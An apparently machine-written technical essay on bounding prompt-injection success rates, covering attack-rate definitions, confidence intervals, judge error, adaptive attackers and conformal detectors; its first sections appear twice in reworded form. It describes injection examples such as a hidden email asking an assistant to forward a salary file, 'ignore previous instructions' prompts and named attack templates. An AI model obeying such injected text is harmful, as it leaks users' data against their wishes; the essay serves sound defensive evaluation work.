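# Statistical upper bounds on prompt injection success, and why they fail against adaptive attackers

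## Prompt injection and what a bound on its success claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text, or token. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow an instruction its legitimate instructions forbid. The problem has grown as developers connect models to inboxes, browsers and company files, where one wrongly followed instruction can leak a document or move money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has called deterministic security guarantees against the attack "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Researchers who cannot prove that an injection never works can still try to bound how often it works. They test the system, count the successful injections and compute an upper bound using a procedure whose result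 is above the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated tests. The bound means little unless readers know which rate it refers to and what kind of attacker it assumes.

### An instruction hidden in an email

An office assistant might be able to read its user's inbox, search the user's files and send mail. The user asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One looks like a supplier's newsletter, but at the bottom, in white type on a white background, the sender has added a request to find the salary file and forward it to an outside address. The assistant's software puts the email in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model responds to the combined text. If it sends the file, the injection has succeeded. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar internal demonstration at OpenAI, in which an automated attacker planted an email in an inbox and the agent,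 which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

Security researchers call this indirect injection, because the attacker never talks to the assistant but hides an instruction in material the model reads. In direct injection, the user types the injected instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who orders a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar. It also includes a case between the two, in which a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The article ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward any matches. The user sent the postscript but may not have written it. OpenAI wants the model to help with the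 email, not run the search, and ask whether the user intended the postscript's request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Database engineers can stop SQL injection with queries that never let the database treat data as a command. He finds no such partition to enforce between the user's words and a stranger's inside a language model, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can teach a model to favour some sources over others, but only as a tendency with some rate of failure.

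Developers aim for models that tend to follow instructions in an order of authority. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then a layer of default guidelines. Retrieved emails, web pages and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states a similar order as a rule on sets. The rule starts with every response the model could give and goes down the ranking from system to developer to user to tool output. At each step, it keeps only the responses that satisfy the new instruction, or drops the instruction if no responses would remain.

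If the developer has included the instruction "never send files outside the company", the rule excludes the newsletter's request. If the developer forgot to include it, the rule, read literally, allows a response that summarises the inbox and forwards the file, because that response satisfies both the user and the newsletter. The *Model Spec* prevents this by giving retrieved text no authority by default. A user can deliberately grant that authority by saying "do what my accountant's email asks", so the same sentence can be an injection in one task and a legitimate request in another. The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match it.

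Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, though people often use the names interchangeably. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, distinguishes them by how the software is built. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. Usage is still unsettled, and OWASP's list of security risks and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*.

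The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters here because much of the evidence on bounds comes from jailbreak experiments. The same mathematics applies to both, since in each case someone searches for a text that makes the model do something it otherwise would not, but I would not expect the percentages from jailbreak experiments to hold for prompt injection.

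## Prompt injection and what a bound on its success claims

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, or fragment of text. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow an instruction its legitimate instructions forbid. The problem has grown as developers connect models to inboxes, browsers and company files, where following one injected instruction can leak a document or move money. OpenAI has called deterministic security guarantees against the attack "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Researchers who cannot prove that an injection never works can still try to bound how often it works. They test the system, count the successful injections and compute a number by a procedure that gives a result above the true rate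 in, say, 95% of repeated tests. This bound means little unless the reader knows which rate it refers to and what kind of attacker it assumes.

### An instruction hidden in an email

A user asks an AI office assistant, which can read their inbox, search their files and send mail, to summarize the morning's messages. One message looks like a supplier's newsletter, but at the bottom, in white type on a white background, the sender has added a request to find a private salary file and forward it to an outside address. The assistant's software puts the email into the same stretch of text as the user's request, and the model responds to the combined text. If it sends the file, the injection has succeeded. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a similar result in an internal OpenAI demonstration. An automated attacker planted an email in an inbox, and the agent, which was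 supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, sent a resignation email to the user's chief executive.

Security researchers call this indirect injection because the attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads and never talks to the assistant. In direct injection, the user types the offending instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot whose user orders it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for one dollar. Another of its examples falls between the two types, because the user sends text that a stranger may have written. The user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it, but a postscript to the article tells the assistant to search the user's mail for "SSN" and forward any matches. OpenAI wants the model to help with the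 email, not run the search, and ask whether the user intended the postscript's request.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Database engineers can stop SQL injection with queries that never let the database treat data as a command. He finds no such partition inside a language model, since "there is only ever 'next token'", so the software can't simply keep a stranger's words apart from the user's. Training can make a model tend to favour some sources over others, but that tendency has a failure rate.

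Developers want models to follow instructions in an order of authority. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then a layer of default guidelines. Retrieved emails, web pages and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the order delegates it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) states a similar order as a rule on sets. The rule starts with every response the model could give and goes down the ranking from system to developer to user to tool output. At each step, it keeps only the responses that satisfy the new instruction. If no responses would remain, it drops that instruction.

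The priority rule blocks the newsletter's request if the developer has written "never send files outside the company". Without that instruction, the rule read literally allows the request, because a response that summarises the inbox *and* forwards the file satisfies both the user and the newsletter. The *Model Spec* addresses this by giving retrieved text no authority by default. But a user can deliberately give it authority by saying "do what my accountant's email asks", so the same sentence can be an injection in one task and a legitimate request in another. The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match it.

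A jailbreak is a different attack from a prompt injection, though people often use the two names interchangeably. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer, usually to get harmful content, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, uses the term only when an application joins trusted and untrusted text, according to the definitions quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. However, OWASP's list of security risks and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue both file jailbreaking under prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out.

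The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking matters for bounds because much of the evidence comes from jailbreak experiments. The same mathematics applies to both, since in each case an attacker searches for text that makes the model do something it otherwise wouldn't. The measured success rates transfer less well, because a jailbreaker reads every answer and can adjust the next attempt, while the sender of the newsletter may learn only whether the salary file arrived.

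### When an attempt counts as a success

V(t, a, r) is the outcome of one attempt on a given model with given defences. It is 1 if the assistant carries out the attacker's instruction, which makes the attempt a violation, and 0 if it does not. The task t consists of the user's request, the developer's instructions and the rest of the inbox; a is the attack text; and r is the model's random sampling. Models usually choose each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same email can fail on one try and work on the next. Averaging V over r gives p(t, a), the probability that this text works on this task in a single try.

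The success rate depends on how "carries out" is defined. The security firm Gray Swan ran a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts qualified. Under that rule, an assistant that forwarded the salaries and then mentioned it in its summary would have withstood the attack. The rule is sensible for a study of concealment, but the owner of the salary file would want a different V.

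Somebody or something also has to compute V. For the forwarded file a short program can inspect the outgoing mail. In jailbreak studies the judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the consequence for single attempts. If the true rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

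where TPR is the share of real violations that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates average 60% and 46%. Rare violations make matters worse. With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will report about 1.1%, eleven times the truth. An error in that direction is at least cautious. A judge that misses violations pushes the measured rate down, and a bound computed from its verdicts can then sit below the true rate however many tests went into it.

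### Three rates that share a name

Testers draw their tasks and attack texts from a fixed source, the reference distribution, such as a benchmark of office tasks paired with a list of known injections. Authors use "attack success rate" for at least three quantities defined in terms of V and such a source.

The average rate is the mean of p(t, a) over the reference distribution, or the chance that one try succeeds with a task and text drawn from it. The k-attempt rate is the chance of at least one success in k tries at the same task. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. The best-attack rate is the success rate of the strongest text available to the attacker, whether or not the testers' source contains it. One can define it for a single text used on every task or for texts tailored to each task, and tailoring cannot lower it.

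A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the task is the inbox summary and the testers have a list of 1,000 injections. On this model, 900 never work, 99 work 2% of the time, and one works 90% of the time.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Draws one text at random and sends it once (average rate) | 0.29% |
| Makes 10 attempts, drawing a text afresh each time | 2.8% |
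| Makes 100 attempts, drawing a text afresh each time | 25% |
| Draws one text and sends it 100 times | 8.7% |
| Sends the best text on the list once | 90% |

A developer who announced "below 1%" would be right about the average rate. But the best-attack rate is at least 90%, and it could be higher because the attacker can write texts that are not on the list.

The two rows for 100 attempts differ because an attacker who keeps resending one text has usually picked one that doesn't work. Using an average p in the formula for k attempts therefore gives the wrong answer whenever some cases are much harder than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the center's attempts to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task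 had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, all 25 tries would fail less than once in a billion. Some tasks evidently stayed hard under repetition, but the average doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't show how harmful each task was, and the five ranged from sending an innocuous email to running a malicious script.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons mixed up success rates from one try with those from many. Huang and colleagues had reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method against 31% for a rival, but they sampled 392 responses to each prompt for their own method, using a scoring model to choose the most promising, and only one for the rival. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time yields at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave the small model Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests with no jailbreak,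 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random. Their judge scored at least one response as a success for 83% of the requests.

AI companies' own figures need the same care. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic has published results for its Claude models at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, whereas OpenAI gave a single score. For Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports attack success rates of 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test from Gray Swan. Both rates are very low, but neither is the success rate of the best possible attack.

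### What the attacker knows and can spend

A static attack set is a list of texts written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. The texts can still be strong. Guo and colleagues built one such set by having an attacking model probe a defending model repeatedly, revise its text after each failure, and submit a final version. They then used the final texts, unchanged, to test other versions of the defender. An adaptive attacker chooses texts using knowledge of the defence being tested or its responses to earlier attempts.

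How well that works depends on the attacker's access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. With access to the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, an attacker can calculate which changes to a text make the forbidden action more likely. With access to scores, the attacker sees the probability the model assigns to each possible token and can tell how close a failed attempt came. With access only to outputs, the attacker sees just the text the model finally wrote. The newsletter's sender has less access than any of these while attacking a stranger's inbox, but may well have bought the same assistant and practised on it.

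The attack budget includes access, computing power and the number of attempts. An attempt can mean either a query made while searching for an attack or an injection sent to the victim. GCG, a well-known automated method that uses the model's weights, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a 20-token suffix, as Nasr and colleagues note. That makes 256,000 queries on the attacker's own machines, after which the victim may receive a single email. A bound "for one attempt" that counts only emails does not account for the queries used to find the suffix.

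Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues adopt this rule and also assume ample computing power, because they think a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources. Microsoft followed the same rule in a public contest built around an email assistant much like the one above. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains that participants knew all the defences and could adapt to each.

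Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the attacker knows a defence's design, but not the model's weights. The design of a commercial product is hard to keep secret, so the assumption is reasonable even though it may seem generous when the attacker is a stranger with a newsletter. A low success rate that depends on the attacker not knowing the design lasts only until the attacker learns it. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

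### What people want an upper bound for

The simplest use of an upper bound is deciding whether to deploy. Suppose a company's assistants will receive 200 injected emails a month, and the company has an upper bound of 1% on the average success rate. It can then expect at most about two leaks a month and decide whether that is acceptable. It needs a bound rather than just an estimate because underestimating the rate is the more harmful mistake. The calculation holds only if the 200 emails resemble draws from the reference distribution. If one sender has found a text that succeeds 90% of the time and uses it in all 200 emails, the company should expect 180 leaks.

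Buyers and researchers also want to compare defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's contest, gives as one motive the lack of an established understanding of how defences compare, especially against adaptive attackers. Upper bounds can mislead in these comparisons in a way that plain averages do not, since one product may have a smaller upper bound only because its maker ran more tests.

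Finally, a bound can help to set permissions. An assistant that only drafts replies for its user to check can tolerate a higher failure rate than one that sends files without asking. David C passes on a stricter rule that doesn't depend on a failure rate: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's newsletter could not open a salary file that the stranger isn't allowed to see. People who do rely on rates need stronger evidence when the possible damage is greater. In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts to inject an AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) agreed that such attacks had become much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which one success could do irreversible damage.

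## Held-out tests and confidence intervals

The most direct way to bound an attack success rate is a held-out test, in which testers run a finished defence on cases that were not used to build it. If some attacks succeed, the count gives an estimate of the success rate with a margin of error. Good defences often stop every attack in the test, but the true rate can still be above zero because the test is finite.

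### What a clean run is worth

Suppose testers draw n cases independently from the reference distribution, and each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. At some rate U it falls to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above U, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so U is a 95% upper confidence bound. Because ln(0.05) is about −3, U is roughly 3/n.

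| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 144 | 2.1% |
| 949 | 0.32% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | one in a million |

An injection success rate of one in a million is a reasonable target for an assistant that reads millions of emails, but few testers can run three million trials when each one takes an agent through a whole task.

The 95% refers to how often the bound would hold over repeated tests, so one clean run of 144 doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system's rate is below 2.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same bound to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, warns against this reading. It also requires testers to fix n in advance. A team that keeps running batches of 144 until one comes back clean will eventually get a 2.1% bound, even for a bad defence.

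The bound holds for the average success rate even if some cases are harder than others. If the attack in case i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that no attack succeeds is the product of all the (1 − p_i), which is never larger than (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average of the p_i. The bound depends much more on the cases being independent.

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with some successes. After k successes in n trials, the upper bound is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time. One success in 144 trials, instead of none, raises the bound from 2.1% to 3.3%. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses this method because it is exact at any sample size, and because deployers can use a one-sided bound to judge how high the rate could be.

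Wilson's method approximates the count with a bell curve. Its limits are the two values of p that solve

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n,

where p̂ is the measured rate and z is 1.96 for 95%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), shrinks to nothing when p̂ is zero. Wilson's upper limit at zero is z²/(n + z²), and *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of web pages that trick agents into leaking data, chose the method for its good behaviour near 0% and 100%. For 0 successes in 144 it gives 2.60%. That is higher than the 2.1% in the table mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Anyone comparing two products' bounds should check that both makers used the same convention.

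### The same 949 cases under different attacks

Many published intervals are based on results from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles email, bank payments, travel bookings or team chat. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task in a workplace with every attacker goal there, which gives 949 cases in the current version, 144 of them in banking. After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

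*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses these cases to compare six fixed attack templates with an attacker that learns. The attacker is a small language model that adds a suffix of up to 30 tokens to the end of a fixed template. Most suffixes fail, so rewarding only success would give it almost nothing to learn from. It therefore also gets a reward based on a second model's judgment of whether each new suffix looks more likely to work than the best one so far. The trained attacker may query the target up to 260 times per case, whereas a template gets one attempt. The table gives success rates for four of the templates and the trained attacker, with 95% Wilson intervals.

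| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.53% (0.23 to 1.23) | 1.60% (0.96 to 2.59) |
| Ignore Previous | 1.58% (0.96 to 2.59) | 0.32% (0.11 to 0.93) |
| Tool Knowledge | 15.49% (13.33 to 17.93) | 0.64% (0.29 to 1.37) |
| Important Instructions | 23.60% (21.01 to 26.41) | 1.17% (0.65 to 2.06) |
| Trained attacker | 58.00% (54.79 to 61.06) | 11.49% (9.61 to 13.67) |

These models are no longer current, so the contrast between rows matters more than the rates. A developer who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only with the Direct template could accurately report an upper limit of 1.23%. On the same cases, the *lower* limit is 21% for the Important Instructions template, which is worded as a note from the user asking the model to do one thing before the main task. Each interval accounts only for sampling error with a fixed attack, so it does not bound the success rate of a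 different attack. The ranking of the two models also depends on the template. Gemini 2.5 Flash looks safer than GPT-5-nano under Direct but about twenty times worse under Important Instructions.

In a starker case, *The Framing Gap* tested ten classes of injection on GPT-4o-mini, 20 times each. Nine classes never worked, and those 180 failures alone would give a 95% upper bound of 1.7% on the success rate. The tenth, which interferes with the agent's choice of tool, worked all 20 times. A tester who wants a bound that covers new kinds of attack has to count the kinds tested, not the trials. If six randomly drawn templates all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of templates that work would be 39%, however many tasks the tester ran each one on.

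Chen and colleagues' trained attacker also beat every template on GPT-4.1-nano, with a success rate of 47.97% against at most 20.48%, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 12.59% against at most 5.69%. Learning mattered more on the harder target, GPT-5-nano. In the banking cases, switching off both the training and the comparison reward cut success on that model from 36.57% to 17.36%, but on GPT-4.1-nano only from 97.69% to 90.51%. Some suffixes worked on many cases besides the one that produced them. One string of near-nonsense built around the word "allelujah" succeeded on 70 of the 949 cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, though on only 2 against GPT-5-nano. The trained attacker also got through Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model built to resist injection.

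Two details of the paper call for caution. In the main text, the suffix follows the Direct template, but the appendix prints the Important Instructions template. The starting point for the 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore either 0.53% or 23.60%, and the gain from training depends on which is correct. The paper also bases Claude 3.5 Sonnet's template results on the 144 banking cases, with two zeros and an upper limit of 2.60% for each. But the other template rates in that column, such as 1.16% and 5.69%, match whole numbers of successes out of 949, not 144. If the zeros also came from 949 cases, their upper limit should be 0.40%.

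### Cases that share a goal

Crossing user tasks with attacker goals produces many cases with little effort, but the cases are not independent. A model that readily sends money to a stranger's account while paying a bill will probably also do so while summarising a statement. Task numbers in *Learning to Inject* imply that the 949 cases contain only 35 attacker goals, or about 27 cases per goal. An earlier version of the benchmark had 629 cases, the number that *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) gives. The 320 additional cases are consistent with eight new goals in the office workplace, each crossed with that workplace's 40 user tasks.

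Survey statisticians handle such grouping with the design effect. Let each outcome have variance v, and let any two outcomes in the same group of m have correlation ρ. Each outcome then shares variance ρv with m − 1 others, and the variance of the average over all n cases is

(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With groups of 27 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.2 = 6.2. The 949 cases are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and a run with no successful injections gives a bound of 1.9%, compared with 0.32% from the simple formula. The real groups are uneven, with 40 cases for each office goal and only 16 for each banking goal, which raises the bound to about 2.2%. If the goal alone decided every outcome, there would be 35 effective trials and the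 bound would be 8%.

This correction matters when estimating the rate for goals outside the list. The ordinary interval is fine for the average over these 949 cases, with only the model's random sampling varying.

A run with no successful attacks also gives no way to estimate the correlation. Some testers resample whole groups at random and measure how much the average varies, but when every group scores zero, so does every resample. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, cautions that the resulting zero-width interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The tester has to take a correlation from earlier tests in which some attacks worked, or assume one. For tests with enough successes, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models, which can separate the sources of variation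 and estimate each item's difficulty.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Attack texts can also duplicate one another. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that automated attack tools may rediscover one injection thousands of times. The report was based on *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice cases. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. He, Wang and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods absent from the training. The highest attack success rate was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

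Those two percentages come from a small test. As Zorz points out, they are 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The Wilson intervals, 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, overlap. The larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the three other setups, but a slightly stronger one in the third.

He and colleagues have more direct evidence of duplication. They had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, for example by pretending that the user's task is already complete. They reduced these descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies, and a grader scored how well the dictionary explained attacks from an unrelated source. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen as its collection of attacks grew. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off near 0.20 out of 1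 on Qwen3-4B, and for PISmith it stalled or fell after the first two of nine rounds. Both tools rewarded variety, but rewording an attack could count as variety. A version that rewarded new strategies reached about 0.60.

He and colleagues studied training data, but duplicates cause the same problem in a test set. Suppose 7,132 test injections all fail, but they are variations on only 20 strategies, and injections that share a strategy succeed or fail together. Treating every injection as an independent trial gives a 95% upper bound of 0.04% on the success rate, whereas counting each strategy as one trial gives 14%.

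Real duplicates vary more than that. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest with 1,433 winning attacks, 46% of which shared four rhetorical patterns, such as a fake prior approval. About 9% of the winners had a nearly identical version that failed, sometimes because of one word. Rewording an attack therefore adds some information, but far less than a new strategy would.

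### Correcting for the judge

AgentDojo's programs check what the agent did, but many studies rely on a language model to judge its output. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported jailbreak success can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives the measured rate that a true rate α produces. Solving it for α corrects a measured rate q:

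α = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language models. They estimate the judge's two rates from a calibration set that people have labelled, and they include the uncertainty of those estimates in the interval. With n test cases, n₀ labelled harmless responses and n₁ labelled violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

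[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

When violations are rare, the middle term dominates. In the earlier example, the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the correction turns its measured rate of 1.09% back into 0.1%. But if the 1% was estimated from 500 labelled responses, that estimate alone adds an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. The upper limit then stays near 1.1% however many attacks the testers run, unless humans label more responses.

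Some judges miss most violations, which can leave an upper bound far too low. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of its alarms was false. Three general-purpose models used as judges caught 65%, 17% and 6%. If a judge reports no successes and has no false positives, the bound on the true rate is U divided by the share of successes it catches. For 144 clean verdicts, the bound is 2.1% with a judge that catches 97%, 12% with one that catches 17%, and 35% with one that catches 6%. Gao's responses came from jailbreaks, so the catch rates for injections could be quite different.

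Those catch rates also have to hold on the new test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction magnifies any mismatch between calibration and test data by a factor of 1/(TPR − FPR). That factor is about six for a judge that catches 17% of violations and rarely raises a false alarm.

A simpler correction multiplies the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually violations. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), this moved one jailbreak method from the highest success rate to the lowest. But precision depends heavily on how common violations are. The judge in the example above has a precision of 99% when half the responses are violations, and 8% when one in a thousand is. Using a precision measured on a balanced set will therefore badly overstate the violation rate when violations are rare.

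### Tuning a defence against the test

This section has so far assumed that the defence was finished before the test began. But developers can download AgentDojo, and many will run it, change the defence and run it again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulate the effect of this kind of reuse in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features and labelled each one by a coin flip, so no classifier could do better than 50%. They held out half the examples and used the rest for training. Their simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the labels in both halves, built a classifier from 500 of them, and measured its accuracy on the held-out half at over 63%. An ordinary 95% interval for 10,000 held-out examples extends about one point either side of the score, but this score was more than 13 points too high.

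If a developer picks the best of 20 defences from a list drawn up before the test, the bound is easy to correct. Each defence gets an error allowance of 0.05/20, and the bound for 144 clean cases rises from 2.1% to 4.1%. The correction is harder when each defence depends on earlier results. One approach, from Dwork and colleagues, is to count the defences the developer could have reached. After k pass-or-fail answers there are 2^k of them, so the error allowance for each must be 0.05/2^k, and the zero-success bound becomes roughly (3 + 0.7k)/n. Twenty such answers raise the bound for 949 independent cases from 0.32% to 1.8%. A developer who reads the full transcript of each failure learns far more than one bit per run, and the bound soon becomes useless.

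Dwork and colleagues also propose a reusable holdout, in which software answers the analyst's queries without showing the held-out data. If the results on the training and held-out data roughly agree, the analyst gets only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. The held-out data can then support a very large number of queries, as long as few of them expose overfitting. In the coin-flip simulation, this method prevented the false 63% result. The held-out data must stay private, so the method can't be used with a benchmark that is already public.

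Lambda's contest shows the same problem among attackers. The organisers ranked 22 teams on ten public scenarios, then again on 21 scenarios they had held back. One team used an attack program that recognised the type of scenario and chose a specialised payload, and it fell at least 13 places in the second ranking. Another team, which used a general set of techniques, rose at least 13 places.

### Uses that survive these problems

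The intervals work well for regression testing, where a developer reruns the same cases after every update. If a fixed template succeeds 5 times in 949 before an update and 60 times after it, the update has weakened the defence, whether or not real attackers would use that template. Because both versions face the same cases, the developer can use McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one version fails and the other doesn't. Two equally vulnerable versions should split these about evenly. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, compares a safety prompt with a policy gate that can block actions. The agent took an unsafe action with the prompt but not the gate in 61 scenarios, and with the gate but not the prompt in none.

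Confidence intervals also help buyers and researchers avoid reading too much into small differences between models. *ChannelGuard* (2026) calculates that 30 runs leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points either way, and that a test of that size can't distinguish 2 leaks from 5. Any comparison between models applies only to the attacks tested, as the reversal between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano showed.

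The intervals are most trustworthy for violations that nobody is trying to cause. For example, an assistant may send the salary file to the wrong colleague because two people share a surname. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures this kind of behaviour by running the target model on documents without injections, and subtracts the result from the attack success rate so that spontaneous behaviour doesn't count as an attack. A company can estimate its rate of such mistakes from a random sample of ordinary work. If 2,995 independent tasks contain none, the bound is 0.1%, and it should hold for next month's work as long as the work stays much the same, because no one is choosing tasks to make the assistant fail.

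## Conformal guarantees for attack detectors

Many developers use a detector to give each email or web page a suspicion score before it reaches the model, and block anything that scores at or above a threshold. A held-out test measures how many attacks get past a threshold the developer has already chosen. With conformal calibration, the developer first chooses the share of attacks to catch, then computes a threshold from known attacks. The resulting guarantee holds however the scores are distributed, even if the detector is poor. But it requires the next attack to be exchangeable with the known ones, which is hard to justify when the attacker can react to the threshold.

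### Setting the threshold by rank

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses a calibration set of attacks that played no part in training the detector. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it for classifiers that output a set of possible labels. For an attack detector, the steps are:

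1. Choose a tolerable miss rate α.
2. Score the n calibration attacks and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and set the threshold at the kth lowest score.
4. Block every new input that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 calibration attacks and a tolerable miss rate of 5%, k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new attack gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of all 100 attacks, including itself. Exchangeability means every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, so the new attack has a 1% chance of landing at each rank and a 5% chance of landing in the bottom five. For any n, the chance of a miss is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. The argument uses only ranks, so it doesn't matter what the scores mean or how the detector produces them.

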